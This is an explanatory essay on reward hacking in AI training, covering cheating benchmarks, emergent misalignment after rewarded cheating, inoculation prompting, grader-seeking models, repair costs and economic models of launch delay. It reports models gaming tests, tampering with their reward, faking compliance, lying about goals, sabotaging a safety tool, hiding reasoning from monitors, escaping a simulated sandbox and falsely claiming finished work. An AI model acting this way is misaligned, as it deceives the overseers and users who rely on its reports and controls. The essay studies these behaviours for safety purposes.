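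Rogero's wording leaves unclear whether the 2% refers to all sessions or only those with cheating. If it refers to all sessions, a company whose agents complete 10,000 sessions a day would see up to 200 severe cases daily. Either way, the study is evidence against a reasonable objection developers might raise to CheatBench, that agents misbehave only when someone plants a temptation. It doesn't give a rate for every kind of work, since people who share coding transcripts may use agents differently from, say, accountants.

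### Do more capable models cheat more?

Studies disagree on whether more capable models exploit their objectives more often. Rogero reports that the rate rose with capability in *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), except among Claude models, and in a 2026 analysis by the coding company Cursor, except among GPT models. The rate fell with capability in *SpecBench* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which covers long coding jobs. AISI saw no clear trend in its cyber tests. METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had run in the same test set-up.

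Task difficulty alone could produce results that point in opposite directions. Suppose an agent cheats only if honest work fails, it finds a shortcut, and it decides to take it. The rate is then the product of three probabilities. In this made-up example, the stronger model is better at honest work and at finding shortcuts, but exactly as willing to use them:

| Model and tasks | Honest work fails | Finds a shortcut | Takes it | Cheating rate |
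|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, ordinary tasks | 50% | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| Stronger, ordinary tasks | 5% | 90% | 50% | about 2% |
| Weaker, impossible tasks | 100% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Stronger, impossible tasks | 100% | 90% | 50% | 45% |

The stronger model cheats less than half as often as the weaker one on ordinary tasks, but more than four times as often on impossible ones. ImpossibleBench tasks are impossible because their tests contradict the task, so honest work cannot pass them. The long tasks in SpecBench may be closer to ordinary ones. Real agents don't fit this pattern exactly, and some take a shortcut without first trying to do the task honestly.

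Phan and colleagues report that, on matched tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than three newer models did, and acted on fewer of those they found. This suggests that newer models are more willing to cheat as well as more skilled at it, but the difference varies by type of task. GPT-5 cheated in 95% of the creative writing tasks, compared with 35% for GPT-6 Astra, but in 5% of the protein design tasks, compared with 70% for Astra.

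How a study defines a hack can also skew the trend it reports. According to Rogero, Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a software benchmark, and the reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. Retrieval undermines the benchmark as a measure of skill, but a customer who wants a bug fixed might welcome it, and Phan and colleagues warn that retrieving a published solution can be legitimate help. If a study counts every lookup as a hack, models that are better at searching will look less honest.

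What counts as an exploit also depends on how the task is worded. In a chess test designed by Dean Valentine, the prompt told agents that the aim was to measure whether they could beat the best chess programs, which no agent can do by its own play. The agents had access to a chess engine, and using it during a game counted as cheating, although the test didn't make clear whether such help was allowed. Astra used the engine in 90% of games. When Phan and colleagues changed only the stated aim, to measuring chess ability with other players, Astra's rate fell to 15% and Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to zero. Each figure is based on only 20 games, but Astra's 75-point drop is too large to be due to chance. Some agents in the original version may have thought they were meant to use the engine.

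The choice of detection method seems to matter less, at least in clear cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared how well hidden tests, language-model judges and a check for edited test files detect hacks on programming problems. The judges caught unambiguous hacks very well, and hidden tests added little. Studies are most likely to disagree about ambiguous cases.

The exceptions for particular model families fit AISI's explanation that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, not only on how capable the model is. A developer shouldn't assume that the next model will cheat more, or that greater ability will fix the problem. It is safer to assume that the next model will find more shortcuts, and to test it on tasks that are hard for that model, since it may not cheat on tasks that were hard for its predecessor.

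### From a rate to a risk

A hack rate is most useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same tasks, with the same prompt and harness. Estimating harm from it takes more information, starting with the number of runs. If an agent has an independent 0.8% chance of hacking each task, the chance of at least one hack in 100 tasks is 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%. At 4.1% per task, it is over 98%. A company that runs agents all day should plan for hacks even with the best model in Gray Swan's table.

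Small samples also make a result of zero less reassuring. Opus 5.5 cheated in none of CheatBench's 20 creative writing tasks, but this doesn't rule out a true cheating rate of 14%, because a model with that rate would still complete all 20 tasks without cheating about one time in 20.

Two hacks that count the same can differ enormously in severity. During one AISI evaluation, which a misconfiguration had made impossible to solve, a model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, though AISI says it could have succeeded against weaker defences. In a table of percentages, this run counts the same as one in which a model looked up an answer online. A developer could reasonably prefer a model that often games formatting checks to one that rarely cheats but attacks other systems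 when it does.

Concealment is harder to correct for because it affects the count itself. Rogero reports Thaman's finding that 72% of hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning, which would make them fairly easy to catch. But the models AISI studied often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning, and when asked afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. A lower rate in a new model could therefore mean that it cheats less or that the monitor misses more of its cheating. AISI tried to estimate how much its monitor misses by running it on examples of cheating that people had already found by hand. This is a sensible check, but it doesn't measure how well the monitor catches cheating that people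 missed.

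## How learned cheating spreads and what repair costs

Several experiments suggest that when training rewards a model for cheating, the damage can spread far beyond the task it cheated on. The developer of a coding model that fakes test results therefore may not be able to treat each exploit as an ordinary bug. A hack rate doesn't show what else the model learned from that training, and common repairs sometimes hide the damage without removing it.

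### Anthropic's experiment on spreading misconduct

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers discovered it by fine-tuning a model to write insecure code. The model began to praise Nazis, lie about factual questions and give dangerous medical advice. Those researchers had picked the bad examples themselves. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) looks for the same effect in a model that learns to cheat through RL.

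In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom describe the Anthropic team's procedure, which they later repeated on other models at AISI. The team began with a pretrained model and made sure it knew some ways to cheat, either by describing the hacks in the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) or by training the model on synthetic documents about them, written to look like ordinary pretraining text. One hack returns an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with. Another ends the program with a success code before the tests can check anything, and a third adds a file that changes the test report to "passed". The team then ran RL in real programming environments vulnerable to these hacks and tested the model on six evaluations unrelated to the training tasks.

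The model learned to cheat, as expected. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and fake compliance with safety rules. Nobody had trained or instructed it to deceive, but when asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that it wanted to hack Anthropic's servers and that admitting this would get it shut down, then made up a reassuring answer about wanting to help people. When researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

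Golechha and colleagues report that the synthetic documents alone had not raised misalignment in Anthropic's model, so the rewarded cheating is the likelier cause. However, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work by Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, found that documents discussing Claude's tendency to hack, without demonstrating it, could raise or lower the hacking rate.

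Ordinary safety training only partly fixed the misalignment. After Anthropic applied RL from human feedback, the model behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in programming tasks. A developer who tested it mainly in chat would have concluded that the training had worked.

### The same experiment on open models

Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment because outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's training environments or Claude's weights. They used four models with downloadable weights and roughly 7 to 120 billion parameters, two each from the Olmo 3 and OpenAI GPT-OSS families. In the version with hints, the system prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them. All four learned to hack anyway under most training settings.

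The wider misconduct was much less consistent. In the worst runs with hints, the overall misalignment score, an average over six tests, was between 4.0% and 6.4%. The version that relied on documents alone reached 12.8% in one run of the smaller Olmo model, mostly because the model misbehaved 65% of the time on one test, Frame Colleague. A second run that differed only in its random seed scored 39% on that test.

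Two further results make the cause less clear. The documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned before any RL, an effect Anthropic had not seen in its own work. The smaller Olmo model also became slightly more misaligned when the researchers trained it with the hacks disabled. The replication supports the claim that learned cheating can spread in models other than Anthropic's, but it doesn't give developers a rate they can plan with.

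It also found a side effect of the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point. With the penalty, models could learn to hack while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. Without it, they reasoned openly about the hack and showed more misalignment elsewhere. Golechha and colleagues suspect that a similar process in commercial training could contribute to misleading reasoning.

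### Permitting the hack during training

Because blocking every exploit is difficult, Anthropic also tried to stop the cheating from spreading. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction during training that permits the shortcut, then removes the instruction afterwards. The model still hacks during training, but it no longer breaks a rule when it does. MacDiarmid and colleagues report that this reduced misalignment by 75–90%. Instructions that strictly forbade hacking had the opposite effect, producing far more misalignment than instructions that encouraged it.

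This is consistent with the CheatBench result that a short reminder stopped most of GPT-6 Astra's cheating, because the reminder came at the time of use, when the model's weights were fixed. During training, a model that ignores a prohibition and scores well learns that disobedience is rewarded. A developer could therefore reasonably permit hacks in training and forbid them in use.

The usual explanation is that permission to cheat breaks the link between cheating and being the kind of system that deceives people, but Rogero notes that researchers don't understand well why the method works. The method also depends on the developer controlling the prompt. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* points out that it becomes less effective when a company trains on real customer sessions, because the customers never gave the permission. The company often can't rerun a session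 with the permission added, because the agent's actions had irreversible effects.

Dubiński and colleagues found a more general weakness they call conditional misalignment, in which a model behaves well on standard questions but badly when the prompt resembles its bad training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

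The researchers then mixed insecure code with harmless chat data. For the second test, they told the model to put its answer in a template that looked like Python code, although the questions had nothing to do with programming.

| Insecure code in the training mix | GPT-4o, plain prompt | GPT-4o, code template | GPT-4.1, plain prompt | GPT-4.1, code template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
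| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Cutting the share of bad data from 90% to 20% barely changed GPT-4o's hidden misconduct. After later training on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat, models could still pass the standard evaluation but misbehave when a prompt contained cues from code.

Inoculation prompting failed in a similar way. The training instruction could bring the misconduct back, and so could harmless prompts of similar form, even ones with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when the models trained on their own outputs or on examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic uses the method. These were small fine-tuning experiments, so they don't show how large the gap would be in a commercial model. Dubiński and colleagues think the repairs may still be worth making because they often remove misconduct from ordinary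 use and reduce it when a trigger is present.

Changing the form of the permission hasn't stopped prompts from reviving the suppressed behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word as the marker, and prompts containing the word still raised misalignment, often even when they negated it. Developers may do better to use the finding to search for triggers before release. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt revives more of the behaviour when it puts the model in an internal state close to the one the training instruction produced. This similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity in wording did.

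### Whether models side with the grader

A model trained with a flawed grader might learn one trick, or it might learn to work out what any grader rewards. The second lesson is more useful to the model because it applies to tasks it has never seen. It is also hard to detect, since a model that follows the grader and a model that follows its developer behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

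*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate them. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents that made opposite claims. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. If each copy then favours what it was taught the grader rewards more than the other does, the model is following the grader. The researchers used training rather than a prompt because a capable model might disbelieve claims in a prompt or recognise a test.

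They applied this to checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) from a capabilities-focused RL run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, widening the gap from 16 percentage points to 78. The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the documents didn't make it less honest, but the results show that much of its honesty depended on what it thought would score well.

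The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding evaluations, where the preferences were about harmless style choices, such as which kind of quotation marks to use. Training on hacks strengthened the trend. The average shift towards the grader's preferences was 86 percentage points in a version of GPT-OSS-120b that others had trained to reward hack, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

These o3 checkpoints often favoured the grader over users and developers, and did so more as training went on. This doesn't establish how much a released model would favour the grader, because OpenAI adds safety training before release. Safety training might fix the problem, or it might teach the model what safety graders reward, and it would be hard to tell which had happened. Højmark and colleagues also found models treating the contrast between user and grader as a test and choosing the user for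 that reason.

### A model trained on the worst environments

Anthropic later tested the effects of flawed environments more directly. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 real RL environments that models had hacked in earlier training runs or that reviewers had found hackable. The researchers then gave the model cybersecurity tasks in which another language model simulated every tool and outside system.

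The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox (a computing environment closed off from other systems) and attack simulated infrastructure, including that of third parties. It would also tamper with its own reward function, give advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly try to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much.

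The comparison with the earlier version of the model is good evidence that heavy exposure to hackable environments caused the change. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, where such environments are a minority. Anthropic believes its investment in cleaning up environments is a major reason its released models are less dangerous. That is plausible, but the company has an interest in the conclusion, and its released models differ from the experimental one in other ways.

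The misconduct was also narrower than in the 2025 experiment. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* explains, the model still refused an ordinary user's request for help with a terrorist plot and an invitation to "go rogue". It complied when the researchers added a visible grader and told it they would score its answer. An alignment test made up of ordinary conversations could therefore miss this misconduct.

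Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both named their RL environments as a source of incidents in 2026 in which their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In a later assessment, Anthropic said it could not identify a single root cause, and that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. It has since added tests that target the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution.

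### Why a reward-seeker might be less dangerous than a schemer

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* compares models like these with what it calls classic schemers. A schemer's copies all share one ambition, which requires control over the world's resources, and they can behave well for years while waiting for a chance to take that control. A fitness-seeker wants whatever training selected for, such as a high score on the current task.

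Redwood Research, which studies how to limit harm from misaligned AI, gives three reasons to worry less about the fitness-seeker. It is often easy to satisfy, because a developer can grant it the high score. Its copies have different goals, so one copy would report another's cheating if reporting were rewarded. It also has to act during the current task, so it is likely to cheat early and visibly, while the stakes are low.

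Fitness-seeking models could still do serious harm. The most immediate danger is work that only looks good. Safety research is hard to check, while capability research produces benchmark results that are easier to check. A company that gives both to fitness-seeking models may therefore get real progress in capabilities but safety work that only looks convincingly like progress. The models' motives may also change during use. One copy might hide a failure, then need to hide the cover-up, and so develop a lasting interest in what its overseers know. It could pass that interest on to other copies through shared memory files or messages.

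Because such a model is easy to satisfy, it is also easy for a person or another AI to bribe. A far more capable model might take control of its reward because doing so would be more reliable than relying on people to keep granting it.

Redwood Research calls the analysis speculative, and much of its reassurance depends on how developers use the models. A model that cares only about its current task has little chance to seize anything during a ten-minute coding job, but a much better chance if the task is to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Selfishness may also protect less than it seems to, because copies can work together when the same exploit serves them all. OpenAI's agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face. According to Rogero, they apparently did so to cheat on their assigned tests.

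Seeing cheating early helps only if developers respond well. If they train against each instance they catch, they may select for models that cheat where nobody looks, which would be closer to schemers. The argument also depends on models having more coherent motives than current ones may have. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes most of their cheating to a jumble of habits that were rewarded in training, combined with motivated reasoning.

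### The price of repair

Anthropic reports that in February 2026, during the RL run for Claude Mythos Preview, it noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to increase its reward for honesty. To fix this, Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments.

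Three days is a small loss, but only because Anthropic noticed quickly. The longer a developer takes to notice a habit, the more training it has to discard to remove it. Anthropic did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack until late in training.

A larger disruption came in April, when new environments were arriving faster than Anthropic could vet them. The company froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month, though not training itself. It rebuilt the underlying software and review process, and required every repaired environment to pass a new certification. It flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix, a figure that includes broken tasks and misconfigurations as well as environments that rewarded hacking. Anthropic gives no breakdown.

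Automated checks still needed human reviewers, who in some cases dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in use. Suppose 100 of a developer's environments are flawed, its monitor flags 90 of them, and reviewers wrongly dismiss a fifth of those flags. The developer repairs 72 and keeps training on the 10 the monitor missed and the 18 the reviewers dismissed.

Anthropic also discovered that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, its written intermediate reasoning. Developers try to avoid this because penalising bad reasoning can teach a model to hide it and keep hacking, as Rogero reports from work by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025). Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that a low-effort audit would probably have caught the mistake.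 It puts the share of faulty environments at 8% and suggests examining 100 random samples of what the graders received. If each sample independently had an 8% chance of showing the fault, and the auditor knew what to look for, the chance of missing it in all 100 would be 0.92^100, or about one in 4,000. The same audit would have only about a 10% chance of catching a fault that affects one environment in 1,000, so sampling is much better at catching common errors than rare exploits.

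Blocking known exploits takes less work than rebuilding an environment, but it tends to need repeating. Rogero describes how the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain GitHub actions that let coding agents cheat, and the agents tried other commands to get around the block. A later Qwen paper, *The Verification Horizon* (Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that monitoring and penalising specific hacking patterns during training reduces the problem without eliminating it. As coding agents become too capable for the software that checks them, Rogero expects checking solutions to become more of a bottleneck than writing them. Developers then have to improve their verifiers again for each more capable model.

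### Who gains from the repairs

Hackable environments are bad for progress as well as safety. Training in them uses computing power to teach a model to pass tests without acquiring the skill, and customers then pay for unreliable work. Discarding training and freezing environments takes time, which seems to support the common claim that safety and progress conflict, but even a developer with no concern for safety would have good reason to repair the cases it can see.

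*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AIs, mostly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often claimed to have finished incomplete work, played down problems and cheated without making it clear on long and difficult projects. The author gives a 70% chance that this behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45% chance that it will almost disappear, on tasks of comparable difficulty for the models of the time. He acknowledges that his evidence is one person's experience with unusually demanding tasks. He also cites a result that should temper the optimism. Mythos still hacked about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, much like its predecessors, although Anthropic was presumably trying to improve this.

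He is more sceptical about work that even experts struggle to judge, such as open-ended safety research. The commercial incentive works through complaints and failed products, and a flaw that nobody notices produces neither. The incentive may even make the problem worse, because a company will earn more by improving appearances if graders and customers both judge by them. He has the impression that models are already improving faster at looking useful than at being useful. Asking a second model to review the work helps, but his own tailored checks resolved only about 80% of one problem and 50% of another.

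Whether repairs mainly speed up capability work depends on how a developer makes them. Better labels for easily checked coding tasks would improve capability research but might do almost nothing for safety research. General methods that lead a model to try hard even where nobody checks would help both, although by default they would do little against a scheming model. Redwood Research's author thinks faster capability progress is bad on the whole, so he wants safety researchers to concentrate on the tasks that are hardest to check and leave everyday coding failures to the companies. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers an argument for leaving some of the sloppiness alone, which is that unreliable AI labour could slow AI development and give people more time. That benefit would have to outweigh the harm from relying on bad work in the meantime, and it disappears if capability research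 gets the reliable models first.

For most visible hacking, then, a developer doesn't have to choose between safety and progress, beyond accepting some delay. It does have to choose when customers wouldn't notice if a repair were skipped. Such repairs include having experts slowly examine work that already looks fine and searching for prompts that revive suppressed behaviour. A company that counts fixes to its coding product as its safety effort is counting work it would have done anyway.

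## Comparing expected benefits with expected harm

Repairs that customers wouldn't notice still take time, and until the developer finishes them nobody gets the benefits of the new model. The simplest way to decide whether a delay is worthwhile is to compare the benefits it costs with the harm it is likely to prevent. Suppose the model would bring benefits worth B a year, so a delay of t years costs tB. A disaster would cause a loss of L, and the developer can use the delay to lower the probability of that disaster by Δp. On average this saves L × Δp, so the delay breaks even when

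Δp = tB / L

One of Anthropic's delays lasted six weeks, or about 0.115 years. The table shows how far the probability must fall to justify a delay of at least that length, where L is measured in years of the model's benefits.

| Loss in a disaster | Break-even fall for six weeks | Break-even fall for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years of benefits | 0.58 percentage points | 5 points |
| 100 years | 0.12 points | 1 point |
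| 1,000 years | 0.012 points | 0.1 points |

These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured L, which also has the most influence on the answer. Raising L from 20 to 1,000 lowers the break-even point by a factor of 50, and people can easily disagree by that much about how bad a disaster would be. A large cyberattack with repairable damage might belong in the first row, while a disaster that killed many people would belong in the last row or beyond it.

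The calculation depends on how much the delay lowers the probability of disaster, not on how high the probability is. A 1% chance of disaster may justify a six-week delay if work done in that time would halve it, while a 30% chance does not if nobody will do anything to reduce it. A developer proposing a delay should be able to name the work, such as checking suspicious training environments or retraining from an earlier checkpoint. The calculation also assumes that no competitor releases a similar model in the meantime, which is often untrue.

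### How much risk would faster growth justify?

Economists have built fuller versions of this comparison for society as a whole. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times their yearly consumption. In this model, society should keep using the AI until that multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, it should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a person's yearly consumption.

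How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which in this model means how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing (a risk aversion of 1), society should use the AI for 40 years. Consumption then grows 55-fold, but the chance of extinction is one in three. With a risk aversion of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society shouldn't start at all at either level of risk aversion. Jones admits that he made up both yearly risk figures.

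His second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk at the start. It compares using AI with never using it, and adds the possibility that AI halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk society should accept.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
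|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk because, with a risk aversion of 2, it adds little to the value of life. If death has a value of 0 and life at today's level of consumption has a value of 6, infinite consumption raises that value only to 7. Once Jones discounts the future, ordinary growth of 2% a year would supply half of that gain anyway, so people should not risk much for the other half. Longer lives don't lose value in the same way, because the gamble then risks years of life to gain more of them.

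Discounting the future less can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction. When Jones does so, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings only infinite consumption, because the future that extinction would destroy counts for more. If AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because the longer lives of future generations count for more too.

To justify a large risk by Jones's reasoning, a developer therefore has to claim that its AI will greatly extend people's lives, which is hard to support for any single model, such as a better coding agent. Jones also compares AI now with no AI ever, whereas a developer usually chooses between now and somewhat later. He acknowledges that it may be best to delay until safety work has reduced the risk. Houlden extended the model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) and found an error in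 his code the following year. In the corrected version, pausing does turn out to be better in some cases.

Jones's planner also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same chance of dying in either case. Jones notes that many people would consider extinction worse, and a planner who shared that view would accept less risk.

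### The best time to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, so many would also die during a delay. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, raising their remaining life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Launching then increases life expectancy if the chance that superintelligence kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

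Like Jones's second model, this compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets the risk fall by a constant percentage each year as safety research advances. In this version, the number of years to wait is

t = (1/r) · ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of catastrophe today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. With Bostrom's death rates, the formula gives these waits:

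| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 0.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 20% | none | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

If the risk is 50%, launching now is better than never launching, but if safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, waiting nine years is better still. Showing that the expected benefits exceed the expected harm is therefore not enough to justify launching now. The best wait is short when safety work is very fast, because the work soon finishes, and often short when it is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk only slightly.

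Under the formula, launching can also be best at a risk that many people would find shocking. When safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk falls to about 19%, however high it started. This is partly because Bostrom counts only people alive today. He notes that his earlier work found that very long delays could be best once future generations count. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that a full judgement would need other considerations. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

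Some of Bostrom's own extensions favour waiting longer to launch superintelligence. These include accounting for risk aversion and for the prospect of slowing ageing without superintelligence, which could let more people survive the wait. If people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to launch in 50 years.

His most practical suggestion for developers is to move quickly until a sufficiently capable system exists and then pause briefly before deploying it widely. He expects safety to improve fastest in the first months after the system is built, because researchers can learn more from it than from its predecessors. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

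That advice suits dangers that begin with deployment. A misspecified objective can cause harm sooner, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. Fixing the problem also takes less work early on. A developer may therefore need to spend some of its time on the environments before a run starts, even if it would learn more from a late pause.

Bostrom also models safety tests in which a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe fails 20% of the time. He recommends that developers launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, rather than fix a launch date. Such tests identify terrible systems much better than moderately dangerous ones. If the risk didn't change between tests, a system with an 80% risk would pass five in a row about once in 3,000 tries, one with a 20% risk 33% of the time, and one with a 10% risk 59% of the time. The model also depends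 on systems not behaving better when they recognise a test, which developers can't take for granted.

### When waiting teaches something

Delaying a launch is most useful when the developer can learn from the delay and could not undo a mistaken launch. Waiting keeps the choice of whether to launch open, a benefit economists call option value. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock apply this idea to governments and consider the case for preserving options overwhelming for anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible.

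*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose sectors can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The technology may cause a disaster, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Society learns about this risk as time passes without a disaster. A sector should adopt the technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, which depends on the chance of a disaster, the chance of being unable to switch back, and the resulting damage.

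In an example from Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 working paper, society initially puts the probability of a disaster at 20% and expects one to take 20 years on average to arrive. If a disaster happens, half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. A year without a disaster lowers the probability only to about 19%, and 20 years lowers it to about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points faster than the old one, and nearly 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

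In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. They assume that damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster progress makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, where a short delay hardly reduces it. The result requires damage large enough that society would abandon the technology after a disaster if it could, and even then it can fail in the early years.

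Acemoglu and Lensman's analysis covers decades of adoption across a whole economy, so its timescale is little help in judging a six-week delay to one model. More usefully, they show that regulators can improve on unrestricted adoption by temporarily barring the technology from the sectors where it could do most harm. A developer can do something similar by letting a new model fix code in a closed test system well before giving it access to live infrastructure.

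The case for waiting depends on being able to learn about harms without using the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that some harms appear only in real use, so developers can't learn about them by waiting. In his model, wider use in the first period makes it more likely that a hidden harm is discovered before the second.

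A small example similar to his model shows how much this matters. Suppose full use of an AI system brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 36% chance that the system is harmful and full use also causes damage of 3 in each period. One period of full use is then worth −0.08 on average, so nobody should adopt the system if there is no prospect of learning.

| How people learn | Can they withdraw the system? | Best first step | Expected value |
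|---|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Yes | Use it fully | 0.56 |
| Only through use | No | Use it at about 44% of full scale | 0.06 |
| Perfect laboratory tests | Yes or no | Wait for the results | 0.64 |

In the first row, full use reveals any harm, and people gain the second-period benefit in the 64% of cases where the system is safe. If they can't withdraw the system, a harmful one also causes damage in the second period, so a partial trial is better. With perfect laboratory tests, people get the same information without using the system.

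Developers have found misspecified objectives both before and after release. Anthropic noticed Claude Mythos Preview writing notes to an imagined reviewer during training. OpenAI learned about the goblins from users, and a longer wait before release might not have revealed them. For faults like these, a limited trial on the company's own servers is often better than an idle delay, because the company can watch the model and withdraw it. The company has more reason to wait before publishing a model's weights, because it can't recall them.

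A trial can also mislead if the harm appears only at greater scale or ability. A model that is too weak to take over a computer network will pass a small trial even if it would do so given the ability. Gans mainly considers familiar harms, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which are easier to observe before they become irreversible.

### When experts disagree about the odds

None of these models can be used to estimate the probability of disaster, and expert estimates differ widely. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a survey in which the median AI expert put existential risk at about 10%, while some writers consider disaster almost certain and others dismiss it. In Jones's first model with a risk aversion of 1, doubling the yearly risk from 1% to 2% reduces the optimal time to use AI from 40 years to zero. Averaging such different opinions would produce a number that looks precise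 but mostly reflects which experts were asked.

Expected value can still be useful when all the serious estimates lead to the same decision. Suppose six weeks of work would remove one-fiftieth of the risk of disaster, whatever its size. If a disaster would mean losing 1,000 years of benefits, the delay is worthwhile for anyone who puts the risk above about 0.6%, so people who put it at 2% and people who put it at 90% can agree to wait. If the loss is 20 years of benefits, the delay is worthwhile only above about 29%, and these two groups would disagree about whether to wait.

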